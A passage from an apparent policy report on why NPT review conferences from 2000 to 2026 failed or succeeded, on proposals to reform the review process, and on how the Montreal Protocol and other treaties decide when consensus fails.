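An explanation for the failed conferences also has to fit 2000 and 2010, when the parties agreed. Most explanations were written about a single conference shortly after it ended, so the table compares all six conferences since 2000. The row on governments covers only the United States, whose policy on the treaty's disarmament commitments changed most between conferences.

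| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final document | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relations among the five | Strained by missile defence | Split over the test ban | Improving | Stalled on further cuts | Near collapse | Openly hostile |
| Joint statement by the five | Yes | Tried and failed | Yes | Yes | Only in January, before the invasion | None; one by three of them |
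| Coalition across political groups | Bargained directly with the five | Divided | Active, chaired by Egypt | Large, without a direct bargain | Active, little influence | Active, little influence |
| New US president since the last conference | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regional dispute | Iraq, settled on the last night | Iran and the Middle East, unsettled | Middle East, settled | Middle East, unsettled | Ukraine, unsettled | Iran, unsettled |
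| Time lost on procedure | Almost none | Over two weeks | Two days | Little | Little | Little |
| President's method | Private talks among twelve states | Statement attached to the agenda | Small group; review in his own name | Small group; full text on the last day | Small group; three drafts | Early draft; all groups consulted |

### Whether the five have to get on

Many analysts think the parties agree when the five nuclear-weapon states are on good terms. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment blames the failures since 2015 mainly on growing discord among the five, chiefly Russia, the United States and China, in a set of short expert comments (Panda, Reif and colleagues, *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?*, 2026). PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully?* (2026), written during the third week of the latest conference, describes "little to no trust" among them.

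The 2000 conference contradicts this explanation. It succeeded even though Russia and China were at odds with Washington over missile defence and the US Senate had just rejected the test ban treaty. Chatham House points to the 1985 conference, which is even harder to explain this way. Nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, yet the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get a consensus.

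Discord among the five nuclear-weapon states doesn't explain 2015 well either. The United States and Britain rejected a text that Russia and China were ready to accept, but the dispute was over a conference on the Middle East, and they had no objection to the disarmament section. In 2026 the five publicly accused one another while cooperating to weaken the draft, and the last open dispute was between one of them and Iran.

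A narrower version of the explanation is that a conference can succeed when the five nuclear-weapon states are on bad terms, as long as they keep their quarrels out of it. In 2000 their joint statement kept their dispute over missile defence out of the conference. They also issued a joint statement early in the 2010 conference, and could not agree on one in 2005. But the 2015 conference failed even though they issued one in its first week, and the 1998 preparatory session also failed after a similar statement. A joint statement is therefore not enough, and probably matters mostly as a sign that all five governments have told their diplomats to look for agreement.

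### Governments, coalitions and procedure

A change of American government seems to explain the contrast between 2005 and 2010, but not the failure in 2015. Bush's administration had rejected some of the commitments of 2000, and Obama's reaffirmed them. Obama was still president in 2015, when the United States rejected a successor to the Middle East plan it had accepted five years earlier. Britain's government also changed during the 2010 conference, and the new one opposed any disarmament timetable without preventing an agreement.

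Potter thought the 2005 conference lacked a coalition like the New Agenda Coalition, which had offered both sides an acceptable approach to disarmament in 2000. He also wrongly predicted that the coalition would "almost certainly" cease to function because its members had grown so far apart. Six of them still issued a joint statement after the 2026 conference. In 2015 an even broader group of 159 states supported the humanitarian statement, but the conference still failed. The five nuclear-weapon states had been willing to negotiate with the coalition in 2000, but they did not respond the same way to any later coalition. The coalition's success therefore depended partly on their willingness to negotiate, which it could not create by itself.

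Procedure explains much of what happened in 2005, but the three later conferences that failed lost little time to procedural disputes. The 2026 conference could easily have started as badly as the 2005 one. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*, delegates feared that the United States would demand votes over Iran's vice-presidency, which could have delayed the work and led to procedural retaliation. Several delegations persuaded the United States not to. The conference therefore avoided the delays of 2005, and it had a draft two weeks earlier than usual. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra 2026) concludes that these new ways of drafting did not overcome the old divisions over compliance, disarmament and regional security.

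The president's method is harder to judge, because presidents who used similar methods got opposite results. Rauf's SIPRI (2015) assessment of that year's conference blamed an "absence of leadership" and poor coordination among its officers, and called the private talks with about twenty delegations undemocratic. Wan noted that some small Southeast Asian delegations also felt excluded. But Cabactulan used a group of similar size in 2010, when the parties agreed, and Zlauvinen used one in 2022, when a single objection prevented agreement. Mukhatzhanova accepts the complaint about exclusion but thinks small groups are still the most efficient way to find wording on contentious subjects. Viet consulted more widely in 2026, and the parties still did not agree.

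No president since Cabactulan has published the review separately under their own name. Doing so would have taken some criticism out of the text that the parties had to adopt, but probably not enough for them to agree. In 2022 the phrase about control by Ukraine's authorities appeared in the steps for the next period as well as in the review. In 2015 the disputed date for a Middle East conference was also a future commitment, so a separate review would not have removed it.

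The rank of the delegates makes little difference either. Potter described the American delegation in 2005 as low-level and mostly inexperienced, and PassBlue found that the major powers again sent mainly lower-level officials in 2026. But an American under secretary of state delivered the rejection in 2015, and Japan's prime minister addressed the 2022 conference.

### The dispute over single issues

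Goodman says that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House similarly warns that deadlock is "almost guaranteed" when governments want a consensus conference to take sides in a regional crisis such as the wars in Iran or Ukraine.

All six conferences faced a regional dispute, so such disputes cannot alone explain why some of them failed. In 2000 the parties settled the argument over Iraq by describing what inspectors had and had not been able to verify. In 2010 they made a regional issue part of the agreement by promising a Middle East conference, which the Japan Times' *Yet another nuclear success* (2010) treated as one of the main results. If the parties had followed Goodman's advice that year, they would have lost the promise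 that helped win over the non-aligned states, and might not have agreed on a document.

His advice would also be unfair to the Arab states, which accepted a permanent treaty in 1995 as part of a bargain that included the Middle East resolution. It is unreasonable to tell them to pursue the resolution elsewhere as a regional matter unless the other forum offers them something. The General Assembly's separate conferences on the zone did, and the subject caused little trouble in 2022, which is the best evidence for Goodman.

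His advice suits wars better. A government at war finds it very hard to accept a sentence that its enemy can use against it, as Russia found in 2022 and Iran in 2026. But both wars raised questions that fall under the treaty, about inspectors' access and attacks on safeguarded sites. A conference that left them out would have reviewed the previous five years without mentioning the main problems for safeguards. The parties can still choose what to ask for. They agreed on Iraq when they recorded the inspectors' findings, and on the Middle East in 2010 when they arranged a meeting. They failed to agree in 2022 over who should control a plant, and in 2026 over a sentence about what one state may "never" do.

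### Whether the regional quarrels hid a wider refusal

Other analysts think Goodman focuses on the last dispute and overlooks the larger ones. *Death by a Thousand Red Lines*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, accepts that Russia alone blocked the 2022 text over Ukraine but calls this "only part of the story", because the parties had been deeply divided over disarmament from the beginning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NPT RevCon Ends in Failure* calls Zaporizhzhia the "final straw". Elbahtimy writes that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 "masked" wide disappointment with weak drafts. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* attributes the 2026 result to a deeper strain, in which governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses as separate.

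Whether the drafts were poor is a separate question from whether the parties would have rejected them without the regional dispute. Almost everybody agrees that they were poor. Rauf moved between the two questions in 2015, when he put the responsibility on the states that rejected the draft but also thought it misleading to assume that the others would have adopted it. Both statements can be true, but only the second bears on Goodman's claim.

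Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- Instructions from capitals. If Austria's or South Africa's delegation had written authority to reject the 2015 or 2022 draft over disarmament, the regional dispute was only the first obstacle.
- Warnings to the president before the last session. A government that intends to block has a reason to say so early, because the president may then change the text.
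- A test without the disputed passage. If the president had deleted the regional paragraph and the parties had still refused the rest, Goodman would be wrong about that conference.

Only the second kind is available, and only for 2022. Mukhatzhanova reports that by the morning of the last day no government had indicated that it would reject the draft, which supports Goodman. Viet could have run the third test in 2026 but chose not to put any version forward. The failed American attempt to save the paragraphs on the review process partly substituted for that test, since the dispute over Iran was about a different part of the draft. However, China objected to splitting the package, and nobody can tell whether it would have accepted the whole.

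Statements of dissatisfaction are a poor guide to whether a state will block agreement. In 2010 Iran's representative told reporters that three issues were "serious obstacles" to success, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The first two were the nuclear-weapon states' refusals to accept 2025 as the date for eliminating their weapons and to give unconditional, legally binding security assurances. The final text contained neither the date nor the assurances, but Iran accepted it. States on both sides also accepted the text despite wanting parts of it weaker, according to an analyst interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) after the conference.

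The evidence therefore favours Goodman's explanation of the immediate cause in 2015 and 2022, but is less clear for 2026. Weak disarmament texts may have contributed indirectly, through the indifference that Elbahtimy saw in 2026. But in 2022 nearly all the parties were ready to accept a poor text, and Russia still rejected it.

### What it costs a government to block

On the opening day of the 2010 conference, the Carnegie Endowment called the custom of universal consensus the review's "Achilles heel", because any state, "be it Iran, Syria, or the US", could block a document to protect itself from criticism. Less than four weeks later, none of the three blocked the document. Every party has that power at every conference, so it cannot explain why the parties sometimes agree.

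The custom of deciding by consensus makes failure likely even when few governments want it. Suppose each of 190 governments had a one per cent chance of finding the final text unacceptable, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be about 15 per cent (0.99^190). Governments do not decide independently, and most small states would hardly ever object alone, so the real chance of agreement is higher. But a text that 99 per cent of the parties can accept may still have two opponents, either of which could block it.

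A government will block a final document if it expects the text to harm it more than having no document and taking the blame. In 2022, Russia preferred brief isolation to endorsing Ukrainian control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In 2010, Iran did not block because the text was mild and blame would have been damaging shortly before a vote on sanctions. Drafters can also make a text less harmful to a government, as they did for Iraq in 2000.

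A government that blocks consensus loses little. The treaty remains in force, earlier commitments stand, and no party has ever been penalized for breaking consensus. Some governments gain from a failure. Potter thought North Korea gained most in 2005, because the conference issued no statement on its withdrawal from the treaty or its nuclear weapons. He also listed Iran, Egypt and the United States among the states that appeared content. One non-nuclear ally of the United States told him that the conference had at least weakened the Non-Aligned Movement. When the United States blocked consensus in 2015, it could expect criticism from Egypt, but Israel's prime minister thanked it the next day.

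Governments have also found ways to share or avoid the blame:

- In 2005 they argued over procedure, so no finished text existed for anyone to reject.
- In 2015 the United States blamed Egypt's refusal to compromise.
- In 2022 Russia submitted its amendments only on the last day. At the preparatory meeting of 2025, too, objections from nuclear-armed states, China among them, emerged on the final day and stopped an agreement on strengthening the review process, as the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* reports.
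- In 2026 neither Washington nor Tehran had to object, because the president withheld the text. Iran then accused the United States of "obstructionism", as New Kerala's *Iran Accuses US of Obstructionism as UN Nuclear Talks Collapse* (2026) reported, and the Americans blamed Iran.

Observers don't always agree on who is to blame either, so a state that blocks consensus suffers less for it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, names American insistence on the sentence about Iran as a key reason for the latest failure. Rauf holds Moscow and Washington equally responsible for weakening the treaty and also blames the NATO allies that rely on nuclear protection. Erath (2022), in *Rejecting Russia’s blackmail means RevCon was a success*, even counted the 2022 conference's lack of a final document in its favour.

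### Which states stood in the way

Four governments have rejected a finished text in open session since 2000, and three of them were nuclear-weapon states. In 2005 and 2026 there was no finished text to reject, so the last column of the table relies on diplomats' and observers' accounts of who held up agreement.

| Tier | Rejected a finished text | Held up agreement without a text to reject |
|---|---|---|
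| The five nuclear-weapon states | United States and Britain (2015), Russia (2022) | United States (2005, 2026) |
| Non-nuclear-weapon states under American nuclear protection | Canada (2015) | None |
| Other non-nuclear-weapon states | None | Egypt (2005), Iran (2005, 2026) |

Counting each government once per conference gives nine cases. Five involve nuclear-weapon states, which make up less than three per cent of the treaty's parties. The United States appears in three of the four failures, and China and France appear in none. Egypt's inclusion is the most debatable, since Johnson thought it was defending the promises of 2000. The entry for the United States in 2026 rests on what diplomats said about a paragraph that the conference never voted on or formally considered.

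Nuclear-weapon states have more reason to block a text, because most of the disarmament language is about their weapons, and they can withstand criticism more easily than small states can. But non-aligned states without a regional dispute have not rejected a finished text since 2000, although they have complained most about weak ones. In 2015 and 2022, many of them were ready to accept drafts they disliked. Mukhatzhanova warned the nuclear-weapon states not to take this for granted.

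The table understates the influence of the five nuclear-weapon states because it leaves out the text they removed before the last day. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea tried to keep the 2026 paragraph urging North Korea to give up its weapons. Russia got it deleted without breaking consensus, and its delegate then praised the draft at the closing session as "a serious compromise". Sethi and Samudra were also not surprised that the paragraph on nuclear sharing disappeared, since France had announced a plan to extend its nuclear cooperation to eight European partners less than two months before the conference.

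### How much six conferences can prove

Even if each of the seven factors in the first table could only be present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways. The parties have held only six conferences since 2000, so many explanations will fit all of them. The most useful comparison is between 2010 and 2015, because the same American president was in office, the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement both times, and delegates lost little time on procedure. The main differences were that by 2015 US–Russian relations had worsened and the parties could no longer agree on a Middle East conference. At the 2015 closing session, the United States attributed the failure entirely to the Middle East dispute. But one pair of cases cannot show that resolving it would have been enough for the conference to succeed.

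The six conferences also influenced one another. Delegates in 2010 remembered the failure of 2005 and wanted to avoid another, and the 2015 dispute was about a promise made in 2010. Wan observed after the 2015 conference that the parties had never adopted a substantive final document twice in a row, which would make the 2015 failure look normal. The failures of 2022 and 2026 are harder to explain this way because each followed another failure.

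Some entries in the table are also judgements people made after they knew the result. Relations among the five in 2000 would probably look worse if Russia had blocked the document on the last night. An analyst who knows that a conference failed will find plenty of warning signs, but successful conferences had them too.

Most of the bargaining takes place in private, and the people who describe it usually took part or heard about it from delegates with a position to defend. The lawyers' group LCNP noted that Russia never plainly stated its reason for objecting in 2022, so everyone who explains that objection is inferring the reason from the text. On the evening the 2026 conference ended, *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, said that "exactly why the review failed isn't yet known". Viet has since given only part of the reason. The CIA's memorandum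 on the 1985 conference, which describes Mexico's uncertain votes, became public only long afterwards. Comparable records from 2015, 2022 and 2026 could show which delegations had orders to object, and to which paragraphs.

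## What the failures changed and how parties tried to repair the review

After the 2026 conference closed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that "the legal commitments and obligations under this Treaty remain", according to the United Nations. Since the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, none of its duties has depended on what a review conference adopts. Non-nuclear-weapon states must still forgo nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states must still pursue disarmament talks. IAEA inspectors work under separate agreements with each government, so their mandate continues when a conference fails.

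The parties can also still manage the review process. On the last morning of the 2026 conference, they agreed where and when to meet next and kept the rule that the five nuclear-weapon states pay 55 per cent of the costs, according to the United Nations transcript.

### What a failed conference stops

Without a final document, the parties cannot update their shared reading of the treaty. Since they last agreed on one, in 2010, an army has occupied a nuclear power plant under safeguards, two nuclear-armed states have bombed inspected sites, and Australia has arranged to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Each government has its own view of what the treaty requires in these cases, and the drafts of 2022 and 2026 that addressed them have no formal status.

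Governments even disagree about what the treaty is for. In 2026 the United States argued that it was primarily a non-proliferation instrument, according to *The NPT after New York* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by the researcher Emmanuelle Maitre. Many non-aligned states consider disarmament more urgent, and many other governments give equal weight to disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Maitre thinks such differences have always existed and are manageable, but that directly opposed views make it hard to rally members behind the treaty.

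Fourteen non-nuclear-weapon states in the Stockholm Initiative, including Germany, Japan and Argentina, told the preparatory committee in *Stepping up efforts* (2024) that the thirteen steps of 2000 and the action plan of 2010 "remain valid" and form the basis for further progress. But the dates in the 2010 plan have all passed, and later events have made much of the rest out of date.

| Subject | What the parties agreed in 2010 | Position by mid-2026 |
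|---|---|---|
| US–Russian arsenals | Both to seek New START's early entry into force | The treaty took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026 without a successor |
| Test ban | The five to ratify; 35 of the 44 required states had done so | 35 again, because Indonesia ratified and Russia withdrew its ratification |
| Material for weapons | Negotiations on a ban to begin immediately | Negotiations have not begun |
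| Reports by the five | Reports due in 2014 | The five reported; the parties have agreed on no later deadline |
| Middle East zone | A conference in 2012 | The conference never met under this mandate |

The next review conference is in 2031, when the last agreed text will be 21 years old. Until then, a non-nuclear-weapon state that wants to measure progress on disarmament must use a plan written for the years 2010 to 2015.

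### Whether failure weakens the treaty

Membership figures give little support to the claim that failed review conferences weaken the treaty. Johnson counted 188 parties in 2005, and the UN now counts 191, including North Korea. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined, so the total can hardly grow, and departures are more informative. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It did so in January 2003, less than three years after the parties had adopted their most ambitious final document, so a successful conference did not stop it from announcing its withdrawal.

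Iran has threatened to leave the treaty. Its parliament began preparing a withdrawal bill in June 2025, within days of Israel's first attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and members raised the idea again that summer when Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions. Article X(1) requires a state that wants to leave to give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Iran would have cited the bombing and the sanctions rather than the review conferences' failure to agree on a final document.

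Iran was still a party at the 2026 conference. The Astana Times' *Third Time is the Charm* (2026) reports that Iran and other states argued there that confidence in the treaty erodes if others can attack Iranian facilities without consequence. A text that addressed the attacks might have given Iran one more reason to stay in the treaty, though this is speculation. The dispute has since moved to other bodies, and the IAEA has reported Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Today, October 2026).

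The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated that nuclear-armed states held about 15,850 warheads in January 2015 and 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than a fifth over a decade in which two review conferences failed. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) also gives the 2025 figure. Most of the fall came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, so it reflects decisions from earlier years. By contrast, Chatham House notes that China's build-up is accelerating and that France has announced an expansion, and Kimball observes that none of the nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits with one another.

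Even so, the failed conferences probably did not cause the build-up. BASIC thinks the erosion of US–Russian arms control has instead undermined confidence in the review. Before New START expired, participants at an event organised by Austria and the Arms Control Association warned that the lack of a replacement could damage the 2026 conference. Washington and Moscow let New START lapse for reasons of their own, which left the other parties with even less progress to review.

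Safeguards coverage kept growing through the failures. The number of states with an Additional Protocol in force rose from 124 in 2015 to about 140 a decade later. Most of the twelve non-nuclear-weapon states that still lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2015 have since brought one into force. Additional Protocols entered into force more slowly than before 2015, but fewer states remained outside. The worst problems of the period were about access, which a count of agreements doesn't measure. Inspectors lost track of Iran's nuclear material after the bombing, and they work at Zaporizhzhia under Russian occupation.

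Attendance has fallen. Johnson reported that 153 parties attended the 2005 conference, while Flatoff and Kimball counted diplomats from 130 states in 2026. Only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement, far fewer than at earlier conferences, according to a European Leadership Network commentary. Small foreign ministries have limited staff, and the commentary warns that they may increasingly prioritize other forums.

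The best argument that the failures had no effect on the treaty is that it works mainly through what governments do between conferences. Most non-nuclear-weapon states carry out their obligations whether or not there is a final document, and Mexico told the 2026 closing session not to confuse the failure of the conference with a failure of the treaty. NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Maitre thinks that diplomacy with Iran and the norm against nuclear testing will matter more to the treaty's legitimacy in the short term than the lack of a final document. Events after the successful 2000 conference support her view. The United States promised in that year's final document to strengthen the ABM Treaty, but left it less than three years later.

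The strongest argument that the failures weaken the treaty is that the damage is slow and would not show up early in counts of members or safeguards agreements. Governments stay in a treaty with weak enforcement partly because they expect others to take it seriously. If conferences keep failing, fewer ministers attend, states that want a result put less effort into getting it, and a government that blocks agreement faces a smaller and less interested audience. Chatham House warns that the case for investing political capital in the treaty could become "progressively harder to make" before 2031. Nakamitsu told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would uphold non-proliferation while disarmament commitments went unmet.

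Some evidence fits this argument. The American delegate said in May 2026 that the conference might have marked the end of the review's "relevancy". Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) also describes the process as becoming irrelevant, although it calls the process the best mechanism for dealing with problems such as nuclear build-ups. But falling attendance could have other causes, including tighter budgets. The American delegate's government had also just refused to drop the sentence on Iran, so the remark was partly an attempt to shift blame.

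So far no state has left the treaty because a review conference failed. The wars and arms build-ups of recent years have other causes, and the failures seem to result mostly from the same disputes. The clearest effect of the failures has been to move some of the treaty's unfinished business to other forums, and they led to this fairly directly on disarmament and the Middle East zone.

### The ban on nuclear weapons

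The United States and Britain rejected the 2015 draft over the Middle East. The draft had also recommended a working group on disarmament law that would decide by consensus, which would have made a ban on nuclear weapons easier to block. When the draft failed, the UN General Assembly set up a working group anyway, under its ordinary voting rules. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and in August 2016 the group voted to recommend negotiations on a ban.

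The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed in July 2017, with 122 states voting in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's. They also promise to help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. The humanitarian initiative that preceded the 2015 conference supplied most of the arguments for the treaty and many of its sponsors.

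More than 70 states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and since 2022 they have held regular meetings, adopted an action plan and appointed a scientific advisory group. *When the cornerstone cracks* (Wunderlich and Bandarra, 2026) lists the treaty's first review conference among the meetings due in New York in late 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. The Netherlands was the only NATO government to take part in the negotiations, and it voted against the treaty.

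The vote allowed supporters to finish a treaty in a few months after decades of failure elsewhere. But no government with nuclear weapons accepted any new duty, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Most of its members had already promised under the NPT not to possess nuclear weapons. Their new commitments were not to host the weapons or threaten to use them, and to help victims. Supporters expect the treaty to work more slowly, by making nuclear weapons less acceptable. The five nuclear-weapon states have not managed to keep it out of the NPT review. The last draft of 2026 still referred to it, although the drafters had cut much of the other disarmament language.

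### The conferences on a Middle East zone

After the 2015 conference the Arab states also took the issue of a Middle East zone to the General Assembly. In December 2018 the Assembly voted, over the opposition of the United States and Israel, to ask the Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone every year until the region's governments had concluded a treaty. The first met in New York in November 2019, and one has met every year since except 2020, when the pandemic postponed it. The seventh is due in late 2026.

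This is close to what the Arab Group proposed in 2015. The Secretary-General convenes the meetings, the United States and Britain cannot postpone them, and no government can prevent a session by staying away. Substantive decisions still need the consensus of the region's states, so Israel could block any of them if it attended. Iran and the Arab states take part, but Israel has never attended, and the United States has also stayed away.

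Wunderlich and Bandarra call the process "relatively resilient", which is fair because the conference has outlasted several wars. The participants issued a political declaration in 2019, and in 2021 they adopted rules of procedure and set up a committee to work between sessions. They have not agreed on a treaty, and a treaty without Israel would not cover the weapons that the Arab states most want to remove.

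The conferences made the 2022 review easier, but Wunderlich and Bandarra argue that parallel forums, while compensating for deadlock, also make the NPT less central and could leave different groups of states with incompatible rules. They want delegates from these forums to report to a full session of the NPT parties, because such reporting now happens mostly at poorly attended side events.

The five nuclear-weapon states discuss doctrine and the risk of war in their own forum, the P5 process. Chatham House says this dialogue has stalled in recent years. It is also a limited substitute for the review because the non-nuclear-weapon states do not take part.

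### Canada's proposal for annual meetings

The NPT has no organisation of its own to oversee how parties carry it out. The IAEA checks safeguards agreements, but it has no mandate to judge compliance with the treaty as a whole, and the parties hold decision-making meetings only every five years. Canada called this an "institutional deficit" in a paper for the 2004 preparatory meeting, building on an Irish initiative of 2000. Jim Wright, a senior Canadian official, made Canada's case to the 2005 conference, and Johnson quotes him at length.

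Canada wanted to replace part of the preparatory process with an annual one-week meeting of all parties to discuss policy and take decisions. The total time spent on the treaty would stay the same. Canada also proposed a standing bureau, a small group of officers serving between conferences, that could call the parties together in an emergency such as a notice of withdrawal. Wright said this would complement the IAEA and the Security Council rather than compete with them. South Korea, Ireland and Sweden were among the governments that favoured giving the parties more powers of this kind.

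North Korea's withdrawal shows both the use and the limits of a bureau that can call emergency meetings. In 2003 nobody had the authority to summon the parties, and the Security Council took no effective action. A bureau could have called a meeting and made North Korea's neighbours and trading partners state a common position. However, North Korea had suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal one day before it took effect, and in 2003 it claimed that only one day of notice remained. An emergency session would have come too late to change its mind before that day passed, and the parties would then have had to agree on what to say about a state whose membership status they still could not define at the 2005 conference.

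Annual meetings would probably have helped more with ordinary business. A text that fails at a five-yearly conference has to wait five years, whereas an annual meeting could take it up again the next year under different political conditions. Governments could also have agreed on small subjects without waiting for a package covering the whole treaty. The 2005 conference took no decision on the plan, and the parties still have neither annual decision-making meetings nor a bureau.

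### The working group and the reports of the five

The 2022 conference revived the subject by setting up a working group on the review process, open to all parties. The group met in Vienna for a week in July 2023, just before the first preparatory session of the new cycle, and looked for ways to make the review more effective, transparent and accountable. The delegates ended the week without agreeing on recommendations.

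Parties kept trying to repair the review in the preparatory committee, but objections on the last day of its May 2025 session blocked a package that had come close to consensus. According to the Arms Control Association, the dispute also ended efforts to agree on separate substantive recommendations, which the chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, had circulated. Ireland then read out a statement for 49 states that wanted more transparency and accountability. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025) attributes the weak ending to the refusal of the five nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies to carry out their disarmament obligations.

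Most proposals for more accountability concern the national reports of the five nuclear-weapon states. The five already submit reports, but each government chooses what to include, and BASIC (2026) has examined how far the reports diverge. Reformers want a session in which the five present their reports and take questions from other parties. A government that leaves out the size of its arsenal would then have to explain the omission to the states that have asked for the figure.

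American allies support this too. Twelve states submitted the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Enhancing transparency for nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and strengthening accountability* (2025), and seven of them, including Germany, Japan and Poland, rely on American nuclear protection. But supporters do not all mean the same thing by transparency. BASIC (2026) warns in a separate report on transparency that governments without a shared understanding of the concept risk talking past one another. The United States, for example, mostly uses the word to criticise China's secrecy about its arsenal, while many non-nuclear-weapon states want all five nuclear-weapon states to provide information that can be checked against their disarmament promises.

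The early drafts of 2026 required the five to present their reports in interactive plenary sessions in every review cycle. Elbahtimy compared them with the text circulated on the last night and found that the drafters had made three changes:

- The duty applied only to "the next review cycle", so the parties would have had to negotiate it again for the one after.
- The words "interactive discussion" were gone.
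- The session had become a "private plenary", a term nobody defined. Elbahtimy thinks it probably meant excluding international organisations, regional bodies and civil society groups.

The remaining text still had some value. Flatoff and Kimball quote a provision for "structured, in-person discussions and exchanges of views" on the reports at the next review conference, so other governments could still have questioned the five. Some officials might also have answered more frankly in private. But outside experts, who often know more about arsenals than small delegations do, could not have checked the answers, and the five would have had less reason to worry about giving poor ones. InDepthNews (2026) quotes civil society observers who thought the whole draft read as if it "was written by the nuclear-armed States".

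The European Leadership Network's commentary gives Washington credit for trying to save these paragraphs on the last day, given the administration's open hostility to multilateral bodies. The attempt failed, and the five nuclear-weapon states and the other parties kept the existing practice.

### A shorter cycle and partial agreements

The more modest Dutch-led proposal of May 2026 would have held the next conference in 2030, returning the series to its pre-pandemic schedule, and dropped one preparatory session, saving two weeks of meetings. Elbahtimy was surprised that its sponsors put it forward, because even basic consultations would have shown that it lacked consensus.

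The Government of the Netherlands has argued for broader changes too, such as strictly enforcing speaking limits from the first day to leave more time for discussion. It stresses that strengthening the review does not mean amending the treaty. This is a legal advantage, since Article VIII lets any of the five nuclear-weapon states veto an amendment. It helps less in practice, because the parties also decide on procedural reforms by consensus, so any government that prefers a weak review can block them.

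Wunderlich and Bandarra suggest that conferences could adopt partial reports covering "islands" of consensus. There is a precedent, since the parties adopted several separate decisions in 1995. Partial reports would prevent one paragraph about Iran or Ukraine from blocking an agreed text on, for instance, the security of nuclear material. But the objections to splitting the package in 2000 and 2026 show how hard this would be. Governments accept paragraphs they dislike in return for others they want, and a state that expects to do worse if the parts are adopted separately has good reason to insist on a single package.

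The parties can take up any of these proposals again when the preparatory committee meets in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028.

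## How other treaties review themselves when consensus fails

NPT parties have never used their right to vote on a final document. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention also try for consensus first, but the three treaties differ in what the parties can do when they don't reach it.

| | Meeting that decides on substance | If consensus fails | Permanent staff |
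|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Review conference, every five years | Two-thirds vote possible, never used for a final document | None of its own; IAEA inspectors check safeguards |
| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the parties, every year | Two-thirds vote, with majorities among both developing and other parties | Small secretariat, with panels of outside experts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Conference of the parties, every year | Two-thirds vote, used repeatedly since 2018 | International inspectorate |
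| Biological Weapons Convention | Review conference, every five years | In practice the proposal fails | Small support unit, no inspectors |

### How the ozone treaty changes its own limits

In 1987 governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before scientists knew how deep the cuts would have to be. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets separate limits for each group of chemicals, beginning in Article 2A with CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It also includes a way to change those limits without a new treaty.

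Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties must assess the limits at least every four years. They first convene expert panels, which report on the state of the ozone layer, the harm from its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. Because the parties meet every year, they can act on the findings soon after receiving them.

The parties may then adopt an "adjustment" under Article 2(9), which can tighten the limits on a listed chemical or correct the figure for how much damage it does. The secretariat must send the parties the proposal at least six months before the meeting. They must seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment.

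The protocol sets a second condition. In 1987 the states in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could together block a proposal. The London Amendment of 1990, reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among all others. Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries. The developing countries could reach two-thirds alone, but the proposal would fail unless at least 21 of the other 40 also supported it. NPT review conferences have no similar rule to protect the five nuclear-weapon states.

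The parties used this procedure at their seventh meeting, in Vienna in December 1995, to tighten the limits on HCFCs. These chemicals had replaced CFCs in many products because they do less damage to the ozone layer, but they still do some. Each industrialised country's cap on HCFC use was its 1989 use of HCFCs plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 use of CFCs. In the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties cited the Article 6 assessments and lowered the 3.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. For a country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, weighted for their effect on ozone, the cap fell from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800.

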